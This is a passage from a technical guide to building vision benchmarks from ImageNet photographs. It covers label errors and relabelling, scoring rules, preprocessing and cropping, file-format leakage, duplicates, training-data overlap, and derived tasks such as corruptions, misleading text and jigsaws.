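Only one photograph in the last class shows a black-footed ferret, a wild North American species. WordNet lists "ferret" as a synonym for the class, and a search for that word would mostly return pet ferrets. A worker who had never seen the wild species had little reason to reject them.

ImageNet has no class for domestic ferrets, so a classifier has no correct label to give them. A model that identified every animal in the black-footed ferret class correctly would score 2 per cent on that class, while one that labelled every pet ferret as black-footed would score at least 82 per cent.

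More votes from non-experts would not help, because most non-experts would make the same mistake. ReaL's method could even preserve such errors, since it counted the original label as a vote on animal images. ReImageNet's annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs, and sometimes went further. For example, they traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a very similar American snake. Nobody can trace thousands of images this way, so a test of wild species needs an expert to check the labels, whichever set it starts from.

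### Scoring images with several right answers

To use the new labels, a builder needs a rule for images with more than one. Volkov and colleagues apply the rule for equivalence lists, so any answer in Lᵢ*, the set of valid labels and their equivalents, counts as correct:

accuracy = (1 / |I \ N|) · Σᵢ αᵢ

αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise

Here I is the set of test images, N is the set of images with no valid class, and the sum runs over the images in I that are not in N. The model's first answer for image i is pᵢ.

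One photograph was originally labeled "computer mouse". ReImageNet gives it eight labels: computer mouse, space bar, desk, sweatshirt, computer keyboard, cellular telephone, T-shirt and window shade. The answer "desk" is wrong by the original label but right by the new rule, which accepts any of the eight. "Printer" is wrong by both.

The rule is lenient, since the answer "T-shirt" gets full credit for a picture of someone's desk. GPT-5.4 scores about the same on images with one label (77.9 per cent), two (76.7 per cent) and six or more (79.0 per cent). Volkov and colleagues think the clutter in scenes with many labels cancels out the advantage of having more accepted answers.

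A stricter test can use only the 31,448 images with one valid label, or crop each photograph to a single object. Anzaku and colleagues propose taking as many of the model's top guesses as the image has valid labels. For the desk photograph, the scorer would compare the model's eight highest-ranked classes with the eight labels. This method needs a ranking of the classes, which a supervised classifier always provides but a language model's short reply doesn't include.

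The builder should also state how the benchmark scores images with no valid class. ReImageNet's formula leaves them out, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* counts any answer to them as correct. With ReImageNet's labels, GPT-5.4 would score 77.6 per cent if the builder left them out, 78.5 if every answer to them counted as right and 74.7 if every answer counted as wrong.

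### Which models gain, and why

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels on the 48,114 images that have a valid class. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the gain divided by the model's error rate on the original labels.

| Model | Kind | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain (points) | Share of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 21% |
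| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 19% |
| SigLIP | image-text model | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 20% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image-text model | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 17% |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised classifier | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised classifier | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 7% |
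| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1% |

They conclude that models are more sensitive to label quality the less they rely on supervised training. The last column supports a slightly different reading. Multimodal language models gain more points than image-text models mainly because they had more errors to recover. Both kinds recover about a fifth of their errors, while the supervised classifiers recover a different share.

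This is probably because the supervised classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, so they were already getting credit on many of the images where other models now gain it. They may also have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. According to ReImageNet, only 87.9 per cent of the original labels on the 50,000 images are right, so a model that named only things present in the images could have matched no more than that. EVA-02 matched 90.7 per cent.

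The 1,886 images with no valid class support the same conclusion. Each model's scores with and without these images imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 75 per cent of them and GPT-5.4 for about 40 per cent. Some of the images may show the labelled class after all, which would explain part of both figures. The large gap between the two models is harder to explain without some influence from the training labels.

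ReImageNet's labels may favour the models whose suggestions its annotators saw. ReaL's labels provide a check, because their candidate names came from image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. With ReaL's labels, GPT-5.4 scores 77.5 per cent and EVA-02 scores 91.4, both close to their scores with ReImageNet's. Any bias is therefore probably small, at least for these two models.

An earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 625 classes and reported larger gains, of up to 10.8 points, but that top figure needs more careful reading. It came from PaliGemma 2, which scored only 37 per cent before the relabelling. The study also counted every answer as right on the 4.3 per cent of images with no valid class, which could account for up to about four of the 10.8 points.

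In both studies, the new labels narrow the gap between kinds of model. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the original labels and by 13.7 on ReImageNet's.

### What to check by hand in a new subset

The easiest first step is to look up every chosen image in both ReImageNet and ReaL. If the task needs one right answer, the builder can keep only the images whose original label is the only valid one in both. This removes cluttered scenes and leaves images that are easier to label than the class as a whole, so the builder should report how many images were removed. The images to inspect first are those on which the two relabellings disagree.

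People who check the labels should see the original label in random order among the names of similar classes, along with the options "none of these" and "unclear". If they see the original label on its own, they will repeat the original mistake. The similar classes should come from all 1,000, since a mislabeled image may belong to a class outside the subset.

Models can help decide which images to check first. Guo used two recent multimodal language models to check the labels of 292 random validation images, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. With ReImageNet as the reference, this method found 47 per cent of the wrong labels, and 68 per cent of the labels it counted as wrong were wrong. That is good enough for choosing which images to check first but would give a poor estimate of the error rate.

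For an estimate, people have to check a random sample. If the true share of wrong labels is p and the sample has n images, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Images checked | Margin if 12% are wrong | Margin if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.4 points | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | ±4.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | ±3.2 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |

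Checking about 400 images is enough for most purposes. A sample of 100 can show that a subset has a serious problem, but it is too small to distinguish an error rate of 6 per cent from one of 12 per cent.

A random sample of this kind will not find a bad class, because 400 images spread over the 91 household classes come to only about four per class. Even if ten images from a class had no errors, a quarter of the labels in that class could still be wrong. To judge a single class, someone has to look at all 50 of its images. Doing this for every household class takes about 13 hours at ten seconds per image, which is little work compared with building the rest of the benchmark.

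Checkers make mistakes too, and a builder can measure how often by mixing in images whose correct labels are known. Guo did this with a volunteer who judged images from other test sets. The volunteer rejected no correct labels but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones, or 29 per cent. With that miss rate, an observed error rate of 10 per cent implies a true rate of 0.10 / (1 − 0.29), or about 14 per cent. Fifty wrong labels would be better than fourteen, which are too few for a precise correction because the true miss rate could be from about 12 to 55 per cent.

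Guo's volunteer also marked 28 per cent of all items as unclear. The builder can report the error rate as a range, counting unclear labels as right for the lower figure and as wrong for the higher one. If a checker finds 20 wrong labels and 40 unclear ones among 200 images, the error rate is between 10 and 30 per cent. A range that wide justifies asking a second person, or an expert, to look at the 40 unclear images.

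## Obtaining and preparing the images

After settling the classes and labels, a benchmark builder has to obtain the photographs and convert them to a format that models accept. Small choices at this stage can change the scores. Two builders who start from the same list of files may crop each picture differently, and either may save the files in a way that reveals the answers.

### Terms of access and copyright

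ImageNet lists the bounding boxes for 2012 openly, but a researcher has to register and accept its terms to download the photographs. Hugging Face prints the terms in full. The main conditions are:

- The researcher may use the photographs only for non-commercial research and education.
- Colleagues may have access only if they first accept the same terms.
- If the researcher works for a company, the terms bind the company too.
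- If the researcher's use leads to a legal claim against Princeton, Stanford or the ImageNet team, the researcher has to defend and compensate them. This includes claims over copies of copyrighted images.

The universities do not promise that the photographs are free of other people's rights. Hugging Face warns that some may be under copyright and notes that the people pictured did not consent. A company that wants to use ImageNet to test a product should take legal advice first or choose other photographs.

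The safest way to publish a derived benchmark is to release a list of file names with the new labels, questions and code. Each user then gets the photographs from ImageNet under the same terms. Some builders publish altered images instead. *LAION-C* (2025), a test made from modified validation images, names each file so that anyone can trace it to the original and look up the image's newer labels in ReImageNet.

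### The version with blurred faces

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of blurring faces by training 15 networks on the original images and again on the blurred ones. They tested each network on the kind of image it was trained on. Average top-1 accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the original images, 69.4 per cent with blurred faces and 69.1 per cent when a grey box covered each face.

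Accuracy fell more in classes where faces overlap the labelled object. In "mask", "harmonica" and "snorkel", faces cover an average of 25 to 31 per cent of the object's bounding box, and top-5 accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Clothing and musical instruments are worth checking first, because faces appear in 59 per cent of clothing images and 48 per cent of musical instrument images, compared with under 2 per cent for birds and insects.

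Networks trained on images with blurred faces had top-1 accuracy 12.8 points lower on "Eskimo dog" and 16.9 points higher on "Siberian husky". This was one of the largest changes, but it had little to do with faces, since most images in these classes show no people. The two classes overlap, and these networks happened to predict "Siberian husky" more often. Top-5 accuracy hardly changed, so a benchmark builder who merges the two classes can ignore the difference.

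These results are for networks trained on images with blurred faces. Most benchmark builders test models that others trained on ordinary photographs, and those models may lose more accuracy on blurred images. Blurring also doesn't guarantee anonymity, since clothing or height can still identify a person.

### File formats and irregular files

Nearly every file is a colour JPEG, but the few exceptions can stop a program. According to *Cleaning the Imagenet Dataset, collected notes* (2016), the file n02105855_2933.JPEG is really a PNG, and 22 JPEGs use CMYK, a colour system for printing that many programs cannot read. TensorFlow distributes software that converts the PNG and corrects the colours of "~12 images", which does not match the count of 22. Hugging Face user francois-rozet reports in *2552th image has an enormous ICC profile (1.5MB)* that one training image in Hugging Face's copy has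 so much colour information attached that it would not open again after being saved as a PNG.

Some programs skip unreadable files without reporting an error, so the builder should count the images in each class after processing. The builder should also check the bounding boxes, because some lie partly or wholly outside their image.

The 2014 development kit lists 1,762 validation images whose boxes, and perhaps labels, are too unclear or wrong to score. The 2016 notes advise keeping these images for classification, but some published scores leave them out, which changed top-1 accuracy by about 0.3 points in one comparison. Class numbers can also be mismatched, since Hugging Face counts from 0 and the server that scores the hidden test set counts from 1.

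### What the usual crop removes

ImageNet's photographs have no standard size or shape. *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution* (2022) gives an average width of 472 pixels (standard deviation 208) and an average height of 405 pixels (standard deviation 179). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a typical size of around 500×400, and *MetH* (2019) notes that most images are wider than they are tall.

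The square input that people associate with ImageNet comes from software that runs before the model. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) describes the usual routine for testing, which has two steps:

1. Resize the photograph, keeping its proportions, until the shorter side has a set length, often 256 pixels.
2. Cut a smaller square from the centre, often 224×224 pixels.

Hugging Face's example record is a photograph from the "vulture" class, 384 pixels wide and 512 high. The first step multiplies both sides by 256/384, which gives 256×341. The second step keeps 224×224 pixels of that:

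share kept = 224² / (256 × 341) ≈ 0.57

The model never sees the other 43 per cent of the picture. The crop removes about 17 per cent of the height at the top and the same at the bottom, so a vulture perched near the top of the frame could lose its head. For any photograph, the share kept is:

(224/256)² × (shorter side / longer side) ≈ 0.77 × (shorter side / longer side)

Even a square photograph loses 23 per cent of its area, and one of 500×400 pixels loses 39 per cent.

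Not everyone uses this routine. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes two others, in which the shorter side shrinks to 224 pixels before the crop or the whole picture is squashed into a square. For the vulture, the choices compare as follows:

| Routine | Share of picture kept | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter side to 256, then central 224×224 | 57% | unchanged |
| Shorter side to 224, then central 224×224 | 75% | unchanged |
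| Squash to 256×256, then central 224×224 | 77% | a third too wide |
| Squash to 224×224 | 100% | a third too wide |

The documentation of *LAION-C* says that its images were "resized to 256x256 pixels and center-cropped to 224x224", which could describe either the first or the third row. A benchmark builder can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the preprocessing code.

The original boxes make it easy to check whether a crop removes the labelled object. If B is the object's box and C is the part of the photograph that the crop keeps, the share of the box that survives is:

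area(B ∩ C) / area(B)

Someone building a benchmark could look at every image where this value is below a half, then either drop the image or make it square by adding plain bars. Adding bars avoids cropping but makes the object appear smaller.

The crop also affects how large things look. In training, the software usually cuts out a random part of each photograph and resizes it to the input size. Suppose a 512×512-pixel photograph contains a ball 100 pixels wide. If a training crop covers a 256×256 area around the ball, resizing it to 224×224 makes the ball 88 pixels wide. The test routine makes the same ball 50 pixels wide. According to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, an object in testing can appear as small as a third of its size in training. Changing the crop can therefore raise or lower a classifier's score without changing what is in the picture.

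*FAVE* (2026) still treats 224 pixels as the standard resolution for ImageNet, but many strong models take larger inputs. In ReImageNet's comparison, SigLIP used 384 pixels and EVA-02 used 448. It is fairest to give every model the same part of the photograph at full resolution and let each model's own software resize it. *FAVE* instead tests its models on crops around the labelled object. This is a reasonable test of fine detail, but cropping reveals the object's location, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

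### What happens when models see one object at a time

Volkov and colleagues used the boxes in ReImageNet to test how much the choice of crop matters. They cut a tight crop around each of 96,051 boxes and scored the models in several ways. On average, a box covered a third of the photograph. "Largest box" uses one crop per photograph. "Any box" counts a photograph as correct if the model is right about at least one of its crops. "Every box" scores each crop separately.

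| Model | Whole image | Largest box | Any box | Every box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 81.7% | 59.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 71.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 58.0% |

The difference between the "any box" and "largest box" scores shows that in about 10 per cent of cases a model gets the largest object wrong but correctly names a smaller one. Volkov and colleagues say this casts doubt on the standard preprocessing, because a centre crop tends to favour the largest object. The evidence is indirect, since they did not compare different centre crops. A photograph with several boxes also gives the model several chances to be right, which raises the "any box" score.

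EVA-02 scored 33.5 points lower on naming the object in every tight crop than on whole images, while Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, scored 15.7 points lower. Gemma 4 was 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole images and slightly ahead on the crops. Part of every model's loss comes from stricter scoring, because a whole image can have several acceptable answers and a crop usually has one. The crops also include many small objects. These changes applied to all the models, so they don't explain why EVA-02 lost about twice as much as Gemma 4. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised classifiers are trained mostly on whole photographs and see few small, tightly cropped objects.

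They then left out boxes that already overlapped and enlarged each remaining crop as far as possible without touching another box. The 38,628 remaining crops covered 82 per cent of the photograph on average. EVA-02 was again well ahead, scoring 77.8 per cent to Gemma 4's 65.8. The extra background probably helped, but objects that overlap nothing else may also be easier to recognise.

The margin left around an object can change how different kinds of model rank, so a builder who crops objects out of ImageNet should test both tight and loose crops before comparing kinds of model.

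### When the file format gives away the answer

GenImage is a benchmark for detectors, programs that decide whether a picture is a photograph or was made by an image generator. It combines ImageNet-1k's photographs with about as many pictures from eight generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, noticed that the two groups also differ in file format and image dimensions. The photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96. The generated pictures are PNGs, which lose no detail, and they are square, with a fixed width for each generator that ranges from 128 to 1,024 pixels across the eight. A detector could therefore score well by recognising traces of JPEG compression, without learning anything about generated pictures.

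To test this, they first saved the generated pictures as JPEGs. Detectors trained on GenImage then began to classify them as real, even at a high quality setting. Compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave, so the team ran a second test with real photographs of faces that had never been compressed. One detector classified 80.5 per cent of these as real when they were PNGs, 94.8 per cent when they were JPEGs at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. These photographs had no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have treated compression as a sign of a real photograph.

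Detectors could also use image size to tell generated pictures from real photographs. They did worse on real photographs about as large as the generated pictures they had trained on. For example, the detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures did well on most photographs but poorly on very small ones.

The team then trained new detectors on photographs and generated pictures with matching compression and similar sizes. The new training sets had about 75,000 pictures instead of 320,000, but average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for one network design and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for another. Accuracy fell in a few cases where the training and test generators produced pictures of the same size, presumably because the old detectors had used that size to identify generated pictures. A later study, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated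 Image Detection* (2024), tests detectors on a corrected subset of GenImage with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures.

The same fault can arise whenever a benchmark mixes ImageNet's photographs with pictures from other sources and the source correlates with the correct answer. It is most serious when models train on the benchmark, because they can learn this correlation. Resaving every file as a JPEG does not fully remove the fault, since ImageNet's photographs would then be compressed twice and the others only once. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this by choosing photographs already at JPEG quality 96 and compressing only the generated pictures.

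Before publishing a benchmark, its builder can train a simple classifier using only each file's width, height, size in bytes and compression setting. If the classifier predicts the answers better than chance, the files need more work.

### Duplicates with conflicting labels

Of the 50,000 validation images, 797 also appear in the training set. Kisel and colleagues report that all 797 have a different label there. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images, with different labels within each pair. In the training set, 5,724 groups of identical images have conflicting labels. The organisers had said they would remove validation images that were already in the training data, but they seem to have looked for duplicates only within each class.

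Duplicates between training and test data usually make a model look better than it is. Here they do the opposite, because a classifier that remembers the training label gives the wrong answer:

| Images removed | OpenCLIP | EfficientNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.61% | 85.56% |
| pairs within the validation set | 84.67% | 85.62% |
| the 797 also in training | 85.27% | 86.51% |
| both | 85.32% | 86.57% |

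These figures imply that OpenCLIP was right on about 44 per cent of the 797 images and EfficientNetV2 on only about 27 per cent. A model that recognises everything in a photograph but has to guess which label counts would be right about half the time if both labels fit equally well. OpenCLIP came fairly close, but EfficientNetV2 did worse, probably because it had trained on the same photographs with the other label.

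Kisel and colleagues also looked for near duplicates, such as a resized copy or a second photograph of the same dam from a slightly different angle. They found 269 validation images that closely matched training images. Removing them changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.03 points, mostly because the labels agreed.

A benchmark builder should remove exact duplicates, since they lower the scores of supervised classifiers for a reason unrelated to vision. Comparing pixels is more reliable than comparing files, because the same picture can be saved as different files. A common way to find near duplicates is to compare embeddings and have a person check the closest matches.

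### Which images the models may already have seen

If a benchmark needs more than 50 images per class, adding training images makes comparisons between supervised classifiers and other models unfair, because the classifiers were trained on those images.

Any collection of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web is likely to include some of ImageNet's validation images, which come almost entirely from Flickr. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched for test images in the training data of seven well-known datasets, including ImageNet and LAION-400M. It compared images by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A score of at least 0.98 counted as an identical image, and one from 0.95 to 0.98 as a near copy.

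They found overlap in every dataset they examined. Identical images usually made up less than 3 per cent of a test set and near copies up to 7 per cent, and the highest total was about 10 per cent. Their search probably missed many more copies. In a trial with known copies, the 0.95 threshold caught all the unchanged images but only 16 per cent of those cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

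Earlier checks for overlap, mostly by the models' developers, gave widely varying results. Ramos and colleagues cite overlaps of under 1 per cent between a set of Instagram photographs and four validation sets, including ImageNet's. OpenCLIP's developers estimated 1 to 5 per cent for the test sets they compared with LAION-400M, and CLIP's developers found up to 21.5 per cent for one of their test sets. The methods differed, so part of the variation may come from how each team defined a copy.

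Developers sometimes leave known overlaps with benchmarks in their training data. *FineVision* (2025), an open training set for models that take images and text, was screened against the images of 66 public benchmarks. Its developers studied the effect of removing the matches but kept them in the released data, because a match does not prove that a test question has leaked.

A simple calculation shows how much overlap could matter. Let r be the share of test images that a model has seen and a its accuracy on the rest. Even if the model gets every image it has seen right, its score rises by no more than:

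r × (1 − a)

If a model classifies 80 per cent of unseen images correctly, having 3 per cent of the test images in its training data adds at most 0.6 points to its score, and having 10 per cent adds at most 2 points. That could change the order of two models with close scores but could not explain a ten-point gap. Overlap can also lower a score if an image had a different label in training, as with ImageNet's own duplicates.

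For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure r, so a builder should assume that the validation images may have been in the training data. How much this matters depends on what the test asks. A model that has seen a photograph captioned "vulture" has an advantage if the test asks for the bird's name, but much less of one if it asks which way the bird is facing.

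## Making new tasks from the existing photographs

Benchmark builders can use a photograph of a vulture to test many things besides whether a model can name the bird. They can damage the picture, write a false name on it, turn it upside down, or ask which way the bird is facing. Only some of these tests rely on ImageNet's label.

| New task | What the label supplies | What the task measures | What the class list prevents |
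|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the image | the right answer | recognition in poor conditions | testing objects that have no class |
| Mix one object's shape with another's texture | one answer for each cue | which cue a model follows | testing many textures, since few classes have a distinctive one |
| Write a false name on the image | the right answer and the false one | whether words override the object | using ambiguous names such as "crane" |
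| Rotate the image or cut it up | nothing | grasp of spatial layout | little, though most photographs have one main object |
| Teach a class from a few examples | which images belong together | learning from examples | being sure that the class is new to the model |
| Pair images that look alike to one model | nothing | noticing details which that model misses | little |
| Have a model write questions | a check on what is present | whatever the questions ask | checking answers about colour, position or number |

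### Damaged images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation images altered by 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog, frost and pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

Some kinds of damage are much harder than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. For one kind of damage, c, the corruption error is:

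CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

Here, s is the severity from 1 to 5, E is the model's top-1 error and A is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 kinds of corruption is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 per cent.

A model can improve this score just by being more accurate on undamaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which counts only the errors that the damage causes. E₀ and A₀ are the two models' errors on the original images:

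relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σₛ (A(s, c) − A₀)

AlexNet's error on the original images was 43.5 per cent and ResNet-50's was 23.9. Suppose that fog raised these to an average of 80 and 60 per cent. ResNet-50's corruption error would be 60/80, or 75 per cent, but its relative error, which compares the increases in error, would be 36.1/36.5, or 99 per cent. ResNet-50 would make fewer mistakes in fog but lose almost as much accuracy as AlexNet. The real results followed this pattern, and relative robustness changed negligibly from AlexNet to ResNet.

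The label is useful only if people can still recognise the object. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C in a different kind of test, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. A builder should check with people that the objects in the most damaged versions are still recognisable before including them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a test that needs no labels. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes, again relative to AlexNet. A model that gave the same answer to everything would get a perfect score, so the score should be reported with the model's accuracy.

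ImageNet-C was meant to test models on kinds of damage absent from their training data, but models trained on web images have been trained on many blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* replaces ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of damage with six artificial ones, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It pools 285 classes into 16 broad groups, with 273 photographs per group.

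Each of these 4,368 photographs appears in 30 versions, which makes about 131,000 test images. The versions of one photograph are not independent, so a margin of error should be based on the 4,368 photographs. That is still enough to distinguish two models that are three points apart, as *LAION-C* was designed to do.

Low scores on such strange images could mean that the distortion had destroyed the information. To check, the team trained a strong model on more than 336,000 distorted images and tested it again:

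| Distortion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images still contained much of the information, although the model may have used traces that a person would not notice. The team also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Anyone using the test to show that models fall short of people would need to rerun it with current models, which would probably outperform people.

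### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tests whether classifiers recognise an object by its overall shape or by its surface. The researchers used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images with two possible answers, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. They concluded that the networks of the time relied too much on texture.

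According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the test has 1,280 images in 16 broad groups, made from 160 pictures for the shapes and 48 for the textures. The score is:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count towards the score. A model with ten answers of each kind gets the same 50 per cent as a model with 500 of each, even though the first model failed on nearly every image. A builder who uses this score should publish both counts.

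*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) finds three faults in the images and the procedure:

- The texture pictures keep colours and parts of outlines, so they also carry information about shape. This is hard to avoid with a class like "clock", which has no real texture of its own.
- Texture takes up more of the image than shape does, so a network has more of it to go on.
- The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

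*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides evidence for the second fault. It removed the texture from the background, leaving it only inside the object's outline, and shape bias rose substantially and consistently across the same 86 networks. The original score therefore depends partly on how much of the picture the texture fills.

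These faults make the score weak evidence about what a network relies on with ordinary photographs, though they do not prove that networks prefer shape. The small number of textures is another reason for caution. Each texture appears in about 27 test images on average, so a single unclear one can affect the results for all of those images. A more direct approach is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

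### Misleading text on the image

Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, wrote the name of one ImageNet class on photographs of another. They were testing LIVE, an image-text model that takes an instruction along with the image. They set two tasks, one to read the text and the other to ignore it and name the object:

| Task | SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
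|---|---|---|
| Read the text | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| Name the object despite the text | 48.3% | 51.5% |

SigLIP 2 takes no instruction, so the tester cannot tell it which of the two answers to give. Its 10.5 per cent shows how often it chose the text over the object, and is not a fair measure of whether it can read.

The second row is also hard to interpret because it omits accuracy on the same photographs without text. A closely related version of LIVE scored 68.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet images with its best instruction, while the SigLIP models in ReImageNet's comparison scored about 85 per cent or more. Adding text may therefore reduce LIVE's accuracy much less than SigLIP 2's, even though their scores with text are three points apart.

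Mao and colleagues put the text in the middle of the picture, where it can cover the object, so some of the drop in performance may come from the covering rather than from the words. A benchmark builder can separate the two effects with three versions of each photograph: one unchanged, one with a blank label, and one with a false name on the label. The drop from the first to the second shows the effect of the covering, and the further drop to the third shows the effect of the words.

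### One item from photograph to score

Hugging Face's example photograph, from the "vulture" class, could become an item in such a test as follows:

1. Look up the photograph in ReImageNet and ReaL. Keep it only if "vulture" is the single valid label in both.
2. Draw a false name at random from the other classes. Draw again if the name is ambiguous or could describe anything in the picture. Suppose the result is "teapot".
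3. Find a space outside the bird's box, within the part of the photograph that the usual central crop keeps. Put a white label with the word "teapot" there. Make a second copy with a blank label of the same size.
4. Ask, "Ignoring any writing, which of these is in the picture?" Offer "vulture", "teapot", "bald eagle" and "container ship" in random order.
5. Give one point for "vulture" and none for anything else. Record "teapot" answers separately, since "bald eagle" is an ordinary mistake about birds.

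The chance level is 25 per cent. The number of photographs needed follows from the same 95 per cent margin-of-error formula as for a label check. Here p is the expected accuracy and m the acceptable margin, both as proportions:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

The result is largest when p is 0.5, so that value is safe to use if nobody knows how hard the test will be. A margin of three points then requires 1,068 photographs, or about one from each class. A test that uses only the 91 household classes would need about 12 from each.

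The builder mainly wants the difference between the blank label and the false name. Both versions use the same photographs, which makes the difference more precise. Let b be the share of photographs that the model gets right with the blank label and wrong with the false name, and c the share for which the reverse is true:

n = 1.96² · (b + c − (b − c)²) / m²

If a trial run gives 0.20 for b and 0.02 for c, the false names lower accuracy by 18 points. Measuring that drop to within three points takes about 800 photographs if both versions use the same ones. It would take about 1,245 for each version if the photographs were different and the accuracies were 90 and 72 per cent.

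### Rotations, positions and jigsaws

Some tasks create their own right answers. If a builder turns a photograph by 90 degrees, the answer is 90 degrees, whatever the photograph shows. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*, used four tasks of this kind:

| Task | Possible answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Say how far the image has turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) | 4 | 25% |
| Say which quarter of the image a patch came from | 4 | 25% |
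| Say whether two altered pictures come from the same photograph | 2 | 50% if both answers are equally common |
| Put four shuffled quarters back in order | 24 | 4.2% |

They used the tasks to train multimodal language models, not to rank them. The photographs came from ImageNet in one experiment and from MMBench and SEED-Bench, two sets of questions about images, in others. Before training, their smaller model scored close to chance on the rotation task, which most people would find easy.

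In the ImageNet experiment, training on the position task raised the share of images for which this model picked the right name out of 200 from 57.1 to 67.1 per cent. Learning to find where a patch belongs therefore seems to help with naming. Nobody compared a range of models, so the experiment doesn't show that models which score well on a position test are better at naming.

In a rotation test, the shape of an image can reveal that it has been turned. Most ImageNet photographs are wider than they are tall, so a tall one has probably been turned on its side. Cropping every photograph to a square before turning it removes this clue. Turns of 45 degrees leave empty corners, which also give away the answer. The builder also has to leave out photographs that have no right way up, such as a pizza seen from above.

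In jigsaws, the difficulty is that two pieces of blue sky may be interchangeable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JigShape*, avoid this by cutting pieces with tabs and matching gaps, like those of a real jigsaw, so that each puzzle has only one solution. They also made a version with plain rectangular pieces. The table shows the share of pieces that three models put in the right place on a 4×4 grid:

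| Model | Interlocking pieces | Rectangular pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the task | 97.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemma3-12B, trained on the task | 97.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The interlocking pieces remove the ambiguity, but their shapes give clues unrelated to the photograph. For example, a piece with two flat sides must be a corner. The two trained models had learned to fit outlines together and made little use of the picture. Rectangular pieces are better for testing whether a model understands pictures, provided someone removes the photographs with interchangeable parts.

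The other models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed fairly close to chance on the 4×4 grid without training on the task. GPT-5.5 fell to 4.4 per cent on an 8×8 grid, where chance is 1.6 per cent. These results date from mid-2026, and newer models may well do better.

The answer format also affects scores. *JigShape* cites an earlier set of small rectangular jigsaws on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77 per cent overall but only 30 per cent when it had to produce the order of the pieces itself.

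ImageNet photographs are suitable for puzzle grids of up to about 4×4, and finer grids need larger pictures. On an ImageNet photograph of average width, even an 8×8 grid would leave pieces less than 60 pixels across. *JigShape*, whose largest puzzles have 256 pieces and are about 3,300 pixels wide, takes none of its photographs from ImageNet.

### Learning a class from a few examples

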